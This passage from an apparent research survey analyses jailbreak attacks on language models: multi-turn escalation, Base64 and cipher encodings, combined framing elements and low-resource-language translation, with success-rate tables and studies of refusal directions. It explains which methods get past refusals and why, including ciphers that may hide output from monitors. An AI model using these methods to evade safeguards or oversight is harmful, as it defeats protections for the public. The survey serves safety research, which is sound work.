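| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition is not a neutral comparison, because each refusal stays in the conversation and may make the next one more likely. The absolute rates should also be treated with caution, because Foot-in-the-Door did so badly when Zhang and colleagues applied stricter judging.

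A second experiment in the survey kept the number of preliminary questions the same and changed how harmful they were. On Llama-3, the final request succeeded 82% of the time after questions of steadily rising harmfulness, 48% after the same range of questions in mixed order, and 46% after only mild questions. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 72%, 66% and 48%. But on Vicuna-7B, mild questions worked as well as rising ones, at 96%, and mixed order lowered the rate to 24%. Gradual escalation therefore has an effect on some models that the number of turns cannot explain, while on others a few mild questions are enough.

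*MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. Each prompt or conversation got only one attempt, so retries during the test can't explain the difference. However, the single prompts were generated by a different method from the conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns.

### Newer models

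Wei, Lee and Erichson also tested several models from 2026 with X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan and revise the attack. They used the 159 HarmBench requests. Each attack had five turns, and failed attacks then got five more. In one condition, the attacker continued the failed conversation. In another, it went back to the most promising point and kept only the parts of the earlier conversation needed to reach that point again.

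| Target model | Five turns | Up to ten turns, full history | Up to ten turns, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

The newer models resist much better than Llama-3.3-70B, but none is immune. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna more than doubles when the attacker gets more turns and drops unhelpful history. ActorBreaker succeeded less often, with a rate against GPT-5.6 Luna of 8.2% in five turns and 24.6% under those same conditions. None of the six models is among the strongest now available.

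Some of the earlier turns evidently worked against the attacker. Returning to the most promising point with the full history that led there added 10.5 percentage points on average, while returning to it with a shortened history added 17.4. Part of the extra gain may come from the replays needed to find the shorter history, because each replay is another attempt.

These rates can't be compared with those from other studies to measure progress, because studies of multi-turn attacks differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also note that developers of commercial models may run separate filters around them, so a low rate may reflect those filters as well as the model's own refusals.

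## Encoded and obfuscated requests

An encoded request puts the whole harmful request in one message, rather than spreading it over several turns as an escalation attack does, but in a form that a person can't read without decoding it. The standard example is Base64, a public scheme for writing any computer data with 64 common characters. It turns every three bytes into four characters, and anyone can reverse it because it uses no key.

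Programmers use Base64 to put images in web pages and attachments in emails, so it is common in pretraining text. Some of that text also contains the decoded version, and a model that learns the mapping predicts such pages better. A large enough model learns it well enough to follow an instruction written entirely in Base64. Safety training probably gives the model no practice with Base64, because people ask for harmful things in ordinary language and the training examples are written the same way.

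### The original experiments

Wei and colleagues used Base64 as their main example of mismatched generalization. They tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing. The developers had therefore had ample opportunity to train against these requests. The researchers read each output and labeled it a harmful answer, a refusal or unclear, which included answers that showed the model had not understood.

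| Attack | Harmful answers, GPT-4 | Harmful answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 with two competing-objectives instructions | 56% | 66% |
| The same with further demands on style and format | 94% | 81% |

The strongest combination did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, succeeding on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

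Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the differences they found across 32 requests are small. Encoding only the request got three harmful answers from GPT-4 and none from Claude, while encoding only the answer got two from GPT-4 and one from Claude. Sending GPT-4 the encoded request with no instructions got five, which supports their conclusion a little. The table does show that neither half of the attack achieves much alone.

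Claude v1.3 provides the best evidence of a mismatch. It refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless question placed inside one, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it specifically against role-play. Despite that training, requests it was meant to refuse still worked when encoded in Base64.

### Why a stronger model could be more exposed

GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly immune to Base64 attacks because it couldn't follow encoded requests, even harmless ones. It gave harmful answers to 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its outputs were unclear. GPT-4 could follow encoded requests, which made it vulnerable. Greater ability added kinds of input that safety training then had to cover, but it did not make models more vulnerable to every attack, since the role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

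Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity," meaning that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model can't flag a Base64 request it can't decode, and a human reviewer may miss it too.

The same pattern appears in recent tests of smaller models. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave 300 harmful requests to each of five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Harmful answers fell from 22.9% for plain requests to 0.1% for Base64 ones, mainly because the models misunderstood 65.6% of the Base64 requests. Mistral 7B, for example, gave a recipe for tomato sauce when asked for help in attacking a database. Of the 343 requests that had drawn harmful answers in plain text, 299 led to misunderstandings when encoded and only 34 to safe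 responses. The automated judge may have counted somewhat too many misunderstandings, but not enough to change the conclusion.

Somewhat larger models can read Base64 and are partly vulnerable to it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B gave at least moderately harmful responses to 20.9% of Base64-encoded requests and Qwen2.5-32B to 17.8%. The researchers left out Llama-3.1-8B because it could not decode Base64.

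Since 2023, models have also learned to reason before they answer, which can make their ability to decode a request a defense. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about its safety policies. A model first generates examples of this reasoning with the relevant policy in its prompt. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on those examples, so that it has to recall the policy by itself. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the policy.

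In the published example, the user sends the o1 model an encoded request for an untraceable payment method and tells it not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request letter by letter, writes it out in English, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. By then the request is in the form that safety training covers best. This is a kind of parity, because the system checking the request can decode it exactly as well as the system that would answer it. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted a set of jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, but it doesn't give a separate figure for encoded requests, and we can't estimate one from a single chosen example.

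### Refusals that ignore the content

A refusal can be as misleading as a tomato sauce recipe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, point out that nearly all tests of encoded attacks use only harmful requests. A model that refuses them all may have recognized the harm or may refuse anything that looks odd. They therefore took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could decode most of this text. They refused it at these rates:

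| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Under this disguise, Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still did so fairly well. A test with only harmful requests would make all four models look safe and nearly equal.

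In an encoded attack, the attacker also adds a template to tell the model that the request is encoded and ask it to work with the encoding. With this template around ordinary, undisguised text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests, so it was reacting mostly to being told about an encoding. Qwen hardly reacted to the template, and its extra refusals came from the altered characters. The result also depends on which characters are used. With another unusual set, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

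This is also a failure to generalize, but the opposite of the one Wei and colleagues described. Safety training carried over to the unfamiliar input, but the model refused because of how the input looked. An encoded request therefore does not always fall outside safety training, and the model does not always treat it as a base model would.

Tülu 3's developers published its intermediate versions, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how later training changed the model's refusals. On plain requests, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless text grew from 55 to 80 percentage points. On disguised requests, it grew from 20 to 46. The effect of training carried over almost fully to the unfamiliar form, but the gap on disguised requests was still 34 points smaller than on plain ones, compared with 35 at the start.

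### What an encoding costs the attacker

For some years, researchers took comfort in the view that encoding a request weakens the model's answer as well as its refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) told graders to heavily penalize any long, unreadable string left by a failed Base64 attack, because the user couldn't read whatever help it contained. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the general effect and reported that attacks that got past a model's guardrails also made the model less useful.

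Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested how far this is still true. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers of deployed systems. Nineteen of them used ciphers. The other nine relied on role-play, injected instructions, optimized suffixes and similar methods. They applied each one to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, and measured the share of a model's normal accuracy that it lost:

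$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Averaged over jailbreaks and benchmarks, the loss in accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. Newer models have since overtaken both. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, followed by average accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks.

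| Model | Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Planning DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2%, 55.1% | 64.6%, 39.1% | 57.6%, 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4%, 77.8% | 74.2%, 56.6% | 66.7%, 48.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5%, 82.4% | 83.3%, 68.5% | 75.8%, 62.7% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 89.9%, 87.8% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 97.0%, 73.2% |

Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered Haiku 4.5's task performance substantially, but the representative ones that the researchers plotted lowered every stronger model's performance by less than 10%. The loss from ciphers shrank more gradually as models got stronger. The stronger models handled Base64 and other simple codes easily, while a few elaborate ciphers remained hard for all of them. Much of the difference came from the ability to decode the text. In a sample of transcripts, decoding success correlated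 at 0.79 with task performance, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Performance still drops on tasks that need long reasoning. On the cloning problems, even the strongest configuration lost about a quarter of its accuracy. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks under nine of the jailbreaks, and its performance fell by 40% on average. It also repeatedly switched from the cipher to plain text, which an outside monitor could have read.

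The older belief therefore no longer offers much protection when strong models answer questions. The study doesn't show that these models comply with harmful encoded requests, because its questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues note that most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The study measures one half of the mismatch, the ability to work in a code, and finds that it is growing. The other half, the ability to refuse encoded requests, could have grown just as fast, especially if models decode a request and then reason about it.

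### Attacks in combination

If safety training covers attacks one by one, an attacker might get through by combining them. Shida and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, with an attack made of three elements: a request for harmful and harmless examples side by side, as if for teaching; an expert role for the model; and an instruction to rate its own answer. The first element alone had a success rate of 14.3%, and all three together reached 71.4%. The researchers argue that the model had learned to resist the elements separately but not together, and they take this as support for mismatched generalization.

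The published rates rest on less data than they seem to. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each of seven categories of harm, but the rates correspond to the number of categories in which the attack worked, which rose from one to five. They report no result for the expert role or the self-rating alone. The expert role added nothing to the other two elements, which also succeeded in five categories without it.

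Even if an increase of this size were well established, it would have another explanation. Suppose that each element adds to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and that a plain request succeeds 1.8% of the time, which is a log-odds of −4. An element that adds 2.2 raises the success rate to 14%, and one that adds 2.7 raises it to 21%. Together they raise the log-odds to 0.9 and the success rate to 71%. This calculation does not depend on whether the model has seen the combination before.

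Wei and colleagues' results on GPT-4 can also be explained without assuming that combining attacks makes them more effective than trying each separately. The three components of their simplest combination succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests on their own. If these chances were independent, an attacker who tried each separately would succeed at least once on 61% of requests, and the combined prompt succeeded on 56%. On Claude v1.3, the combined prompt succeeded on 66% of requests, more than the 48% that the same calculation gives for separate attempts.

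I would not count the gpt-oss-20b result as evidence for mismatched generalization.

It shows a stronger attack. The combination contains no encoding or other unfamiliar form of input, and Shida and colleagues list educational framing, the purpose of their first element, as an example of competing objectives. They also offer another explanation, that making several demands at once overloads the model's reasoning about safety. Because gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning, one could check whether that reasoning refers to the policy less often under the full attack. Testing for mismatched generalization would require comparing combinations that put equal pressure on the model to comply, some that appeared in safety training and some that did not.

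### Does the model register the harm?

For encoded requests, the first of the four tests depends on whether the model can read the code. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with five ciphers that are rare in pretraining data and probes that detect harmful intent from a model's activations. The researchers measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful text above a random harmless one (50% for guessing). On enciphered text, the probes scored only 57% to 67%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read and write each cipher, the same probes scored 96% to 99% without retraining.

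Once a model understands a code, harmful requests written in it can produce much the same internal signal as harmful requests in plain language. This is evidence against the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which the model understands the request but its ability to recognize harm doesn't extend to the code. But the fine-tuning may have tied the cipher to plain language more closely than pretraining ties Base64 to it, and the model doesn't necessarily use every signal that a probe can find.

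*HARC* found that hiding a request in a programming task weakened both the harmfulness and the refusal signals in the prompt, and reported only a moderate recovery once the model was writing its answer. By the second test, such an attack clearly changes the model's state before the first response token. Zhang and colleagues used probes to try to determine whether their disguised text destroys the information about harm or merely leaves it unused, but they withdrew the result when a control failed.

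Nobody seems to have run the third test, restoring refusal by steering, on Base64 requests. It would need harmless encoded requests as a control, since a model like Llama-3.1-8B can refuse everything in an unfamiliar format without any steering. The closest evidence comes from a pruning experiment on the Qwen models, in which removing weights involved in producing harmful content cut the share of harmful responses to Base64 requests from about 20% to 2% or 3%. Encoded and plain requests therefore seem to rely on the same mechanism for harmful answers, and to differ in whether anything stops the model from using it. The fourth test is still open for encoded requests, because Qi and colleagues included none in their 2024 experiments with recovery training, and the cipher attack in the later ICLR version of the paper was uninformative.

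### An answer with no ordinary refusal prefix

When the attacker also asks for the answer in Base64, a refusal would no longer naturally begin with "I cannot". Base64 encodes text three bytes at a time from the start, so answers that open with the same words still open with the same encoded characters. But the model sees these as different tokens from the English words, and training on plain-language refusals did little to make them likely. If safety training mostly taught the model to favor a few English openings, that preference may not carry over to an answer that contains no English.

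GPT-4 usually ignored the requested format and refused in English. It refused 94% of the time when only the answer was supposed to be in Base64, and 66% of the time when the request was encoded too. Losing the ordinary prefix alone was therefore rarely enough to cause harm. If the effects of encoding the request and the answer had added up, GPT-4 would have given harmful answers to about 12% of requests, but it gave them to 34%.

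Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of encoded output by saying that what a model has already written in its answer influences whether it refuses. A model that answers an encoded request in English writes harmful words in a form that its training covered, and these may trigger a refusal, whereas Base64 output contains no words in that form. But answering in English also makes the familiar refusal available at the first token. The published rates don't distinguish refusals at the start from refusals partway through, so they can't separate these two effects.

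A defender of the early-token explanation can reasonably reply that a refusal would still have had to appear in the opening, and that a refusal there, encoded or not, would probably have prevented the harm. The strongest support for this reply is that changing only the form of the answer, with the encoded request held fixed, raised harmful answers from 9% to 34% on GPT-4 and from none to 38% on Claude. The increase came from something about the answer, quite possibly its opening.

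The early-token explanation accounts less well for the opposite comparison. Both models nearly always refused when a plain request asked for an encoded answer, even though the usual prefix was just as out of place there. They complied much more often when the request was also encoded, so the form of the request was already affecting whether they would refuse before they wrote anything.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) accommodates both results by dividing mismatched generalization into two kinds. In the input kind, safety training did not cover the request, as with ciphers or poorly represented languages. In the output kind, it covered the request but not the beginning of the answer, as with prefilling. Shallow alignment is then a special case of mismatched generalization, and a Base64 request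 with a Base64 answer exploits both kinds. The division matters for defense because a filter can in principle decode and block an encoded request before it reaches the model, but a plain request followed by a prefilled answer may look like any other request that the model would refuse.

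## Requests in low-resource languages

Translation, like encoding, changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Unlike Base64, a low-resource language has speakers, who can get past a model's safety training without meaning to attack the model.

Researchers usually sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a language high-resource if its share exceeds 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. The number of speakers doesn't affect the classification, so Bengali falls in their lowest tier despite having about 285 million speakers, although other studies place it in the middle tier.

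### The first results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried the simplest version of the attack. They put 520 AdvBench requests through Google Translate, sent the translations to GPT-4, and translated its answers back into English. They did this in 12 languages and labeled the answers by hand. These are some of the results:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
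|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The paper is best known for a 79% success rate, which is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the last four languages in the table. No single language reached that rate. If successes in the four languages were independent, an attacker who tried all four would succeed 84% of the time, so the high figure comes from having four attempts. The combined rate was 21.9% for four medium-resource languages and 11.0% for four high-resource ones.

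Base64 worked on only 0.2% of the same requests. Wei and colleagues had found it much more effective against an earlier GPT-4, and Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had since added defenses against it. If so, those defenses did not extend to Zulu. Yong and colleagues attribute their results to mismatched generalization, in which GPT-4 understood these languages well enough to give harmful help but had not learned to refuse in them. They add that their study shows how the attack works but does not show why it works.

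Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into nine languages, three from each resource tier. They counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from unsafe ones.

| Language tier | ChatGPT, unsafe | ChatGPT, irrelevant | GPT-4, unsafe | GPT-4, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| High-resource | 4.3% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
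| Medium-resource | 11.3% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Low-resource | 14.9% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 6.4% |

These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, mostly because the two studies tested different languages. Where they tested the same language, GPT-4's rates were broadly similar, for example 12.7% and 13.3% in Bengali. The resource tiers are only a rough guide to how often a model answers unsafely. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali prompts but only 7.9% of the Swahili ones, which is lower than the 18.1% for Thai, a medium-resource language.

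### Unsafe answers and useless ones

A model that understands a language poorly can fail to refuse a request without giving any harmful help. When a request mentioned a hacking script, GPT-4 sometimes took "script" to mean the script of a play. It refused less than 5% of requests in Hmong, the lowest rate of any language in the study, but about two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. As a result, it gave harmful answers less often in Hmong than in Zulu.

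The same distinction may explain a large disagreement about Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports unsafe answers to at most 8 of 75 requests in Yoruba and none in English. The first study sorted answers into refusals and compliance, so a muddled attempt could count as compliance, while the second used a classifier to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The requests and the translation software also differed, and no Yoruba speaker checked the classifier's labels.

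Poor comprehension can make a model look safer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test in which four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to summarize in English the harmful goal of a text. They identified 99.2% of the goals in English texts but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. In a related test, their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. But genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the harmless answers in English and only 23.3% to 60.8% in the six other languages tested. Many of the remaining harmless answers were unusable.

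*TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, reports harmful answers and off-target answers side by side. Models also gave more off-target answers to harmless prompts in these languages than in English, as one would expect if comprehension were part of the problem. Automated scoring adds error. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed refusals and false alarms, while a detector trained on African languages scored above 90.

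### Newer models

The gap seems to have narrowed in some settings for commercial models, but it has not disappeared. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With only 14 requests per language, one answer shifts a rate by about seven points, but a drop from 90% to 35% is too large to dismiss.

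By contrast, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found no consistent advantage for attackers who used other languages in multi-turn attacks on agents built on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next. Telugu and Urdu, the lowest-resource of the seven languages, ranked among the two most effective for a model only once between them. Weak performance may hide some vulnerability here too, because agents that used their tools badly in another language could fail to complete the harmful task.

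Switching languages can also make a model more cautious. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on security-related requests in English and Korean, and the models gave less harmful content in Korean. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and made the requests directly, the difference was small in closed models, and open models gave more harmful content in Korean than in English. Korean is a medium-resource language, so these results are weak evidence about Hausa or Igala.

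### A shared refusal direction

Wang and colleagues tested whether models refuse through a separate mechanism in each language, in which case safety training in English would have no reason to carry over. Using PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages, they computed a refusal direction from the English requests and removed it while models answered in the other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

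Even before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 3.8% in Russian. What it learned about refusing was therefore not tied to the words "I cannot", which is evidence against a simple version of the early-token explanation, in which training only made a few English phrases more likely.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no sign of a shared direction in four African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers then used the calculation that Chowdhury and colleagues applied to role-play, measuring how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless questions remained in each language. For the corrected translations, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters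 gave these results at one middle layer:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The culturally adapted questions gave similar figures, so unfamiliar metaphors and references are not the main cause. The main cause may be poor language ability. Native speakers who read the answers found repetition, switches into other languages and, in Amharic, corrupted script. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that how the models split Amharic words into tokens probably distorted the measurements. But Mistral also gave a coherent, harmful answer in Swahili, so it had evidently interpreted the request correctly.

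The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues studied 14 languages, and models refuse fairly reliably in 13 of them. Before computing each direction, the researchers also discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Their directions therefore describe refusal where it works. Oppong and colleagues kept all the requests and studied languages where refusal often fails. If a model rarely refuses in Hausa, the difference between harmful and harmless requests there can't reflect much refusal.

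In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested languages between these extremes on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction while the model answered in English raised compliance only from 4.9% to 5.9%.

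So the English direction can cause refusal even in languages where the model almost never refuses without steering, but a direction computed from one of those languages has little effect in other languages. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was unrelated to the English one at the layer used for steering but resembled it more at later layers. A reading near zero at one layer, like those in the table above, is therefore weak evidence that a model has no refusal signal at all. Ivanova could check the translations only through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

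### Harm that registers too weakly

Even when languages share a direction, a model may not refuse harmful requests that don't move it far enough along that direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. Their measure of separation supports this only partly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Harmful and harmless requests were better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

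*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) offers an explanation that fits this case better. The researchers extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages.

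Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages and scored each request by its position along that direction. In most languages, a harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

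An invented example shows how a model can distinguish harmful requests well and still refuse badly. Suppose that it refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and that the scores of harmful requests have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $\tau$ be 5 and $\sigma$ be 1:

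| | Mean score, harmful | Mean score, harmless | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| Low-resource language | 4.8 | 1.8 | 42% |

In the low-resource language, a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one 98% of the time. The scores contain nearly all the information needed to tell the two apart, but the model's refusal threshold suits English. With a threshold of 3.3, the model would refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

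Steering experiments support this account. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that adds the direction when a request looks harmful and removes it when the request looks harmless. After they calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 54.5 percentage points, compared with 34.1 points without it. For Qwen and Gemma, calibration on high-resource languages alone also widened the difference. The models still did not refuse some harmful requests with the direction added, so a misplaced threshold does not fully explain the failures.

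The contrast in the paper's title is also overstated. Aziz and colleagues measured the score at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than recognition of harm. A low score there could mean that the model only weakly recognized the harm, or that it recognized the harm well but passed on only part of the signal. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the harmfulness direction at the end of the request itself.

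Either way, the model's state differs before it starts to answer, so the missing refusal prefix results from the failure, as it does in role-play.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

According to the persona explanation, refusing is a habit of the assistant character. If so, refusals should be weaker in languages where the model has a weaker version of that character.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed Qwen3-32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average was 0.846 in the high-resource tier, 0.777 in the middle tier and only 0.577 in the low-resource tier. Two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so random variation can't account for the range.

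Similarity rose with a language's share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.774), and so did the length of the axis (0.904). The shorter axis in low-resource languages means that the assistant and the other characters were less distinct. The model's default state in these languages was also farther from the assistant end of the English axis. Smaller shifts might therefore be enough to take the model out of its assistant persona.

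These measurements may partly reflect how well the model knows each language. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and questions, and no person checked the translations. The model played its roles fully in 82.4% of answers in high-resource languages but only 37.9% in low-resource ones. The correlations were almost the same, however, when the researchers used every answer. Low-resource languages also need more tokens for the same text, and a higher token count independently predicted lower similarity. Even in Spanish and German, the default state fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues set for activation capping in English. Position on an English axis must therefore reflect more than how firmly the model holds its assistant persona.

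An axis can differ from the English one without being weak, as the Chinese results show. The Chinese axis had a similarity to English of only 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language, but it was the longest of all 31. Of the 30 languages other than English, Chinese also had the default state closest to the English assistant end. Qwen3 was developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company, so it has probably seen much more Chinese than Common Crawl would suggest. The researchers speculate that the model's Chinese assistant is defined partly by following rules. When they attacked the model with a persona jailbreak in Chinese, it never gave the clear, useful harmful help that counted as a success.

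Yoo and colleagues tested that jailbreak in a steering experiment in the nine MultiJail languages, combining each harmful request with a translated prompt that casts the model as an amoral character. Without steering, the attack obtained clear harmful help 51.1% of the time. Strong steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering away along the English axis.

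The difference is statistically reliable but small, considering how far apart some of the axes are. The English axis evidently captures most of what matters for this attack in the other languages. Every request in the experiment included the persona jailbreak, so the experiment tested how steering affects a role-play attack in nine languages but did not test whether translation alone weakens the assistant persona. Testing that would require translated requests without the jailbreak. Researchers could check whether those requests lie farther from the assistant end of the axis than their English originals, and whether steering toward that end restores refusals without causing refusals of harmless requests.

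An older result from Deng and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that a persona jailbreak needs only a small push in a low-resource language. They used the same amoral character against ChatGPT. With the persona prompt in English and the request in another language, 80.9% of answers were unsafe, and the rate varied little between language tiers. When they translated the persona prompt too, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instructions. A persona may be easier to displace in a low-resource language, but it is also harder for the attacker to describe the replacement.

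### One training gap, described twice

Mismatched generalization and a weaker assistant persona are largely compatible explanations here. A model that has seen little Swahili has probably seen few refusals in Swahili and few examples of an assistant speaking it. Mismatched generalization emphasizes the missing refusals, while the persona explanation emphasizes the underdeveloped character. Both predict that more training in the language will improve safety.

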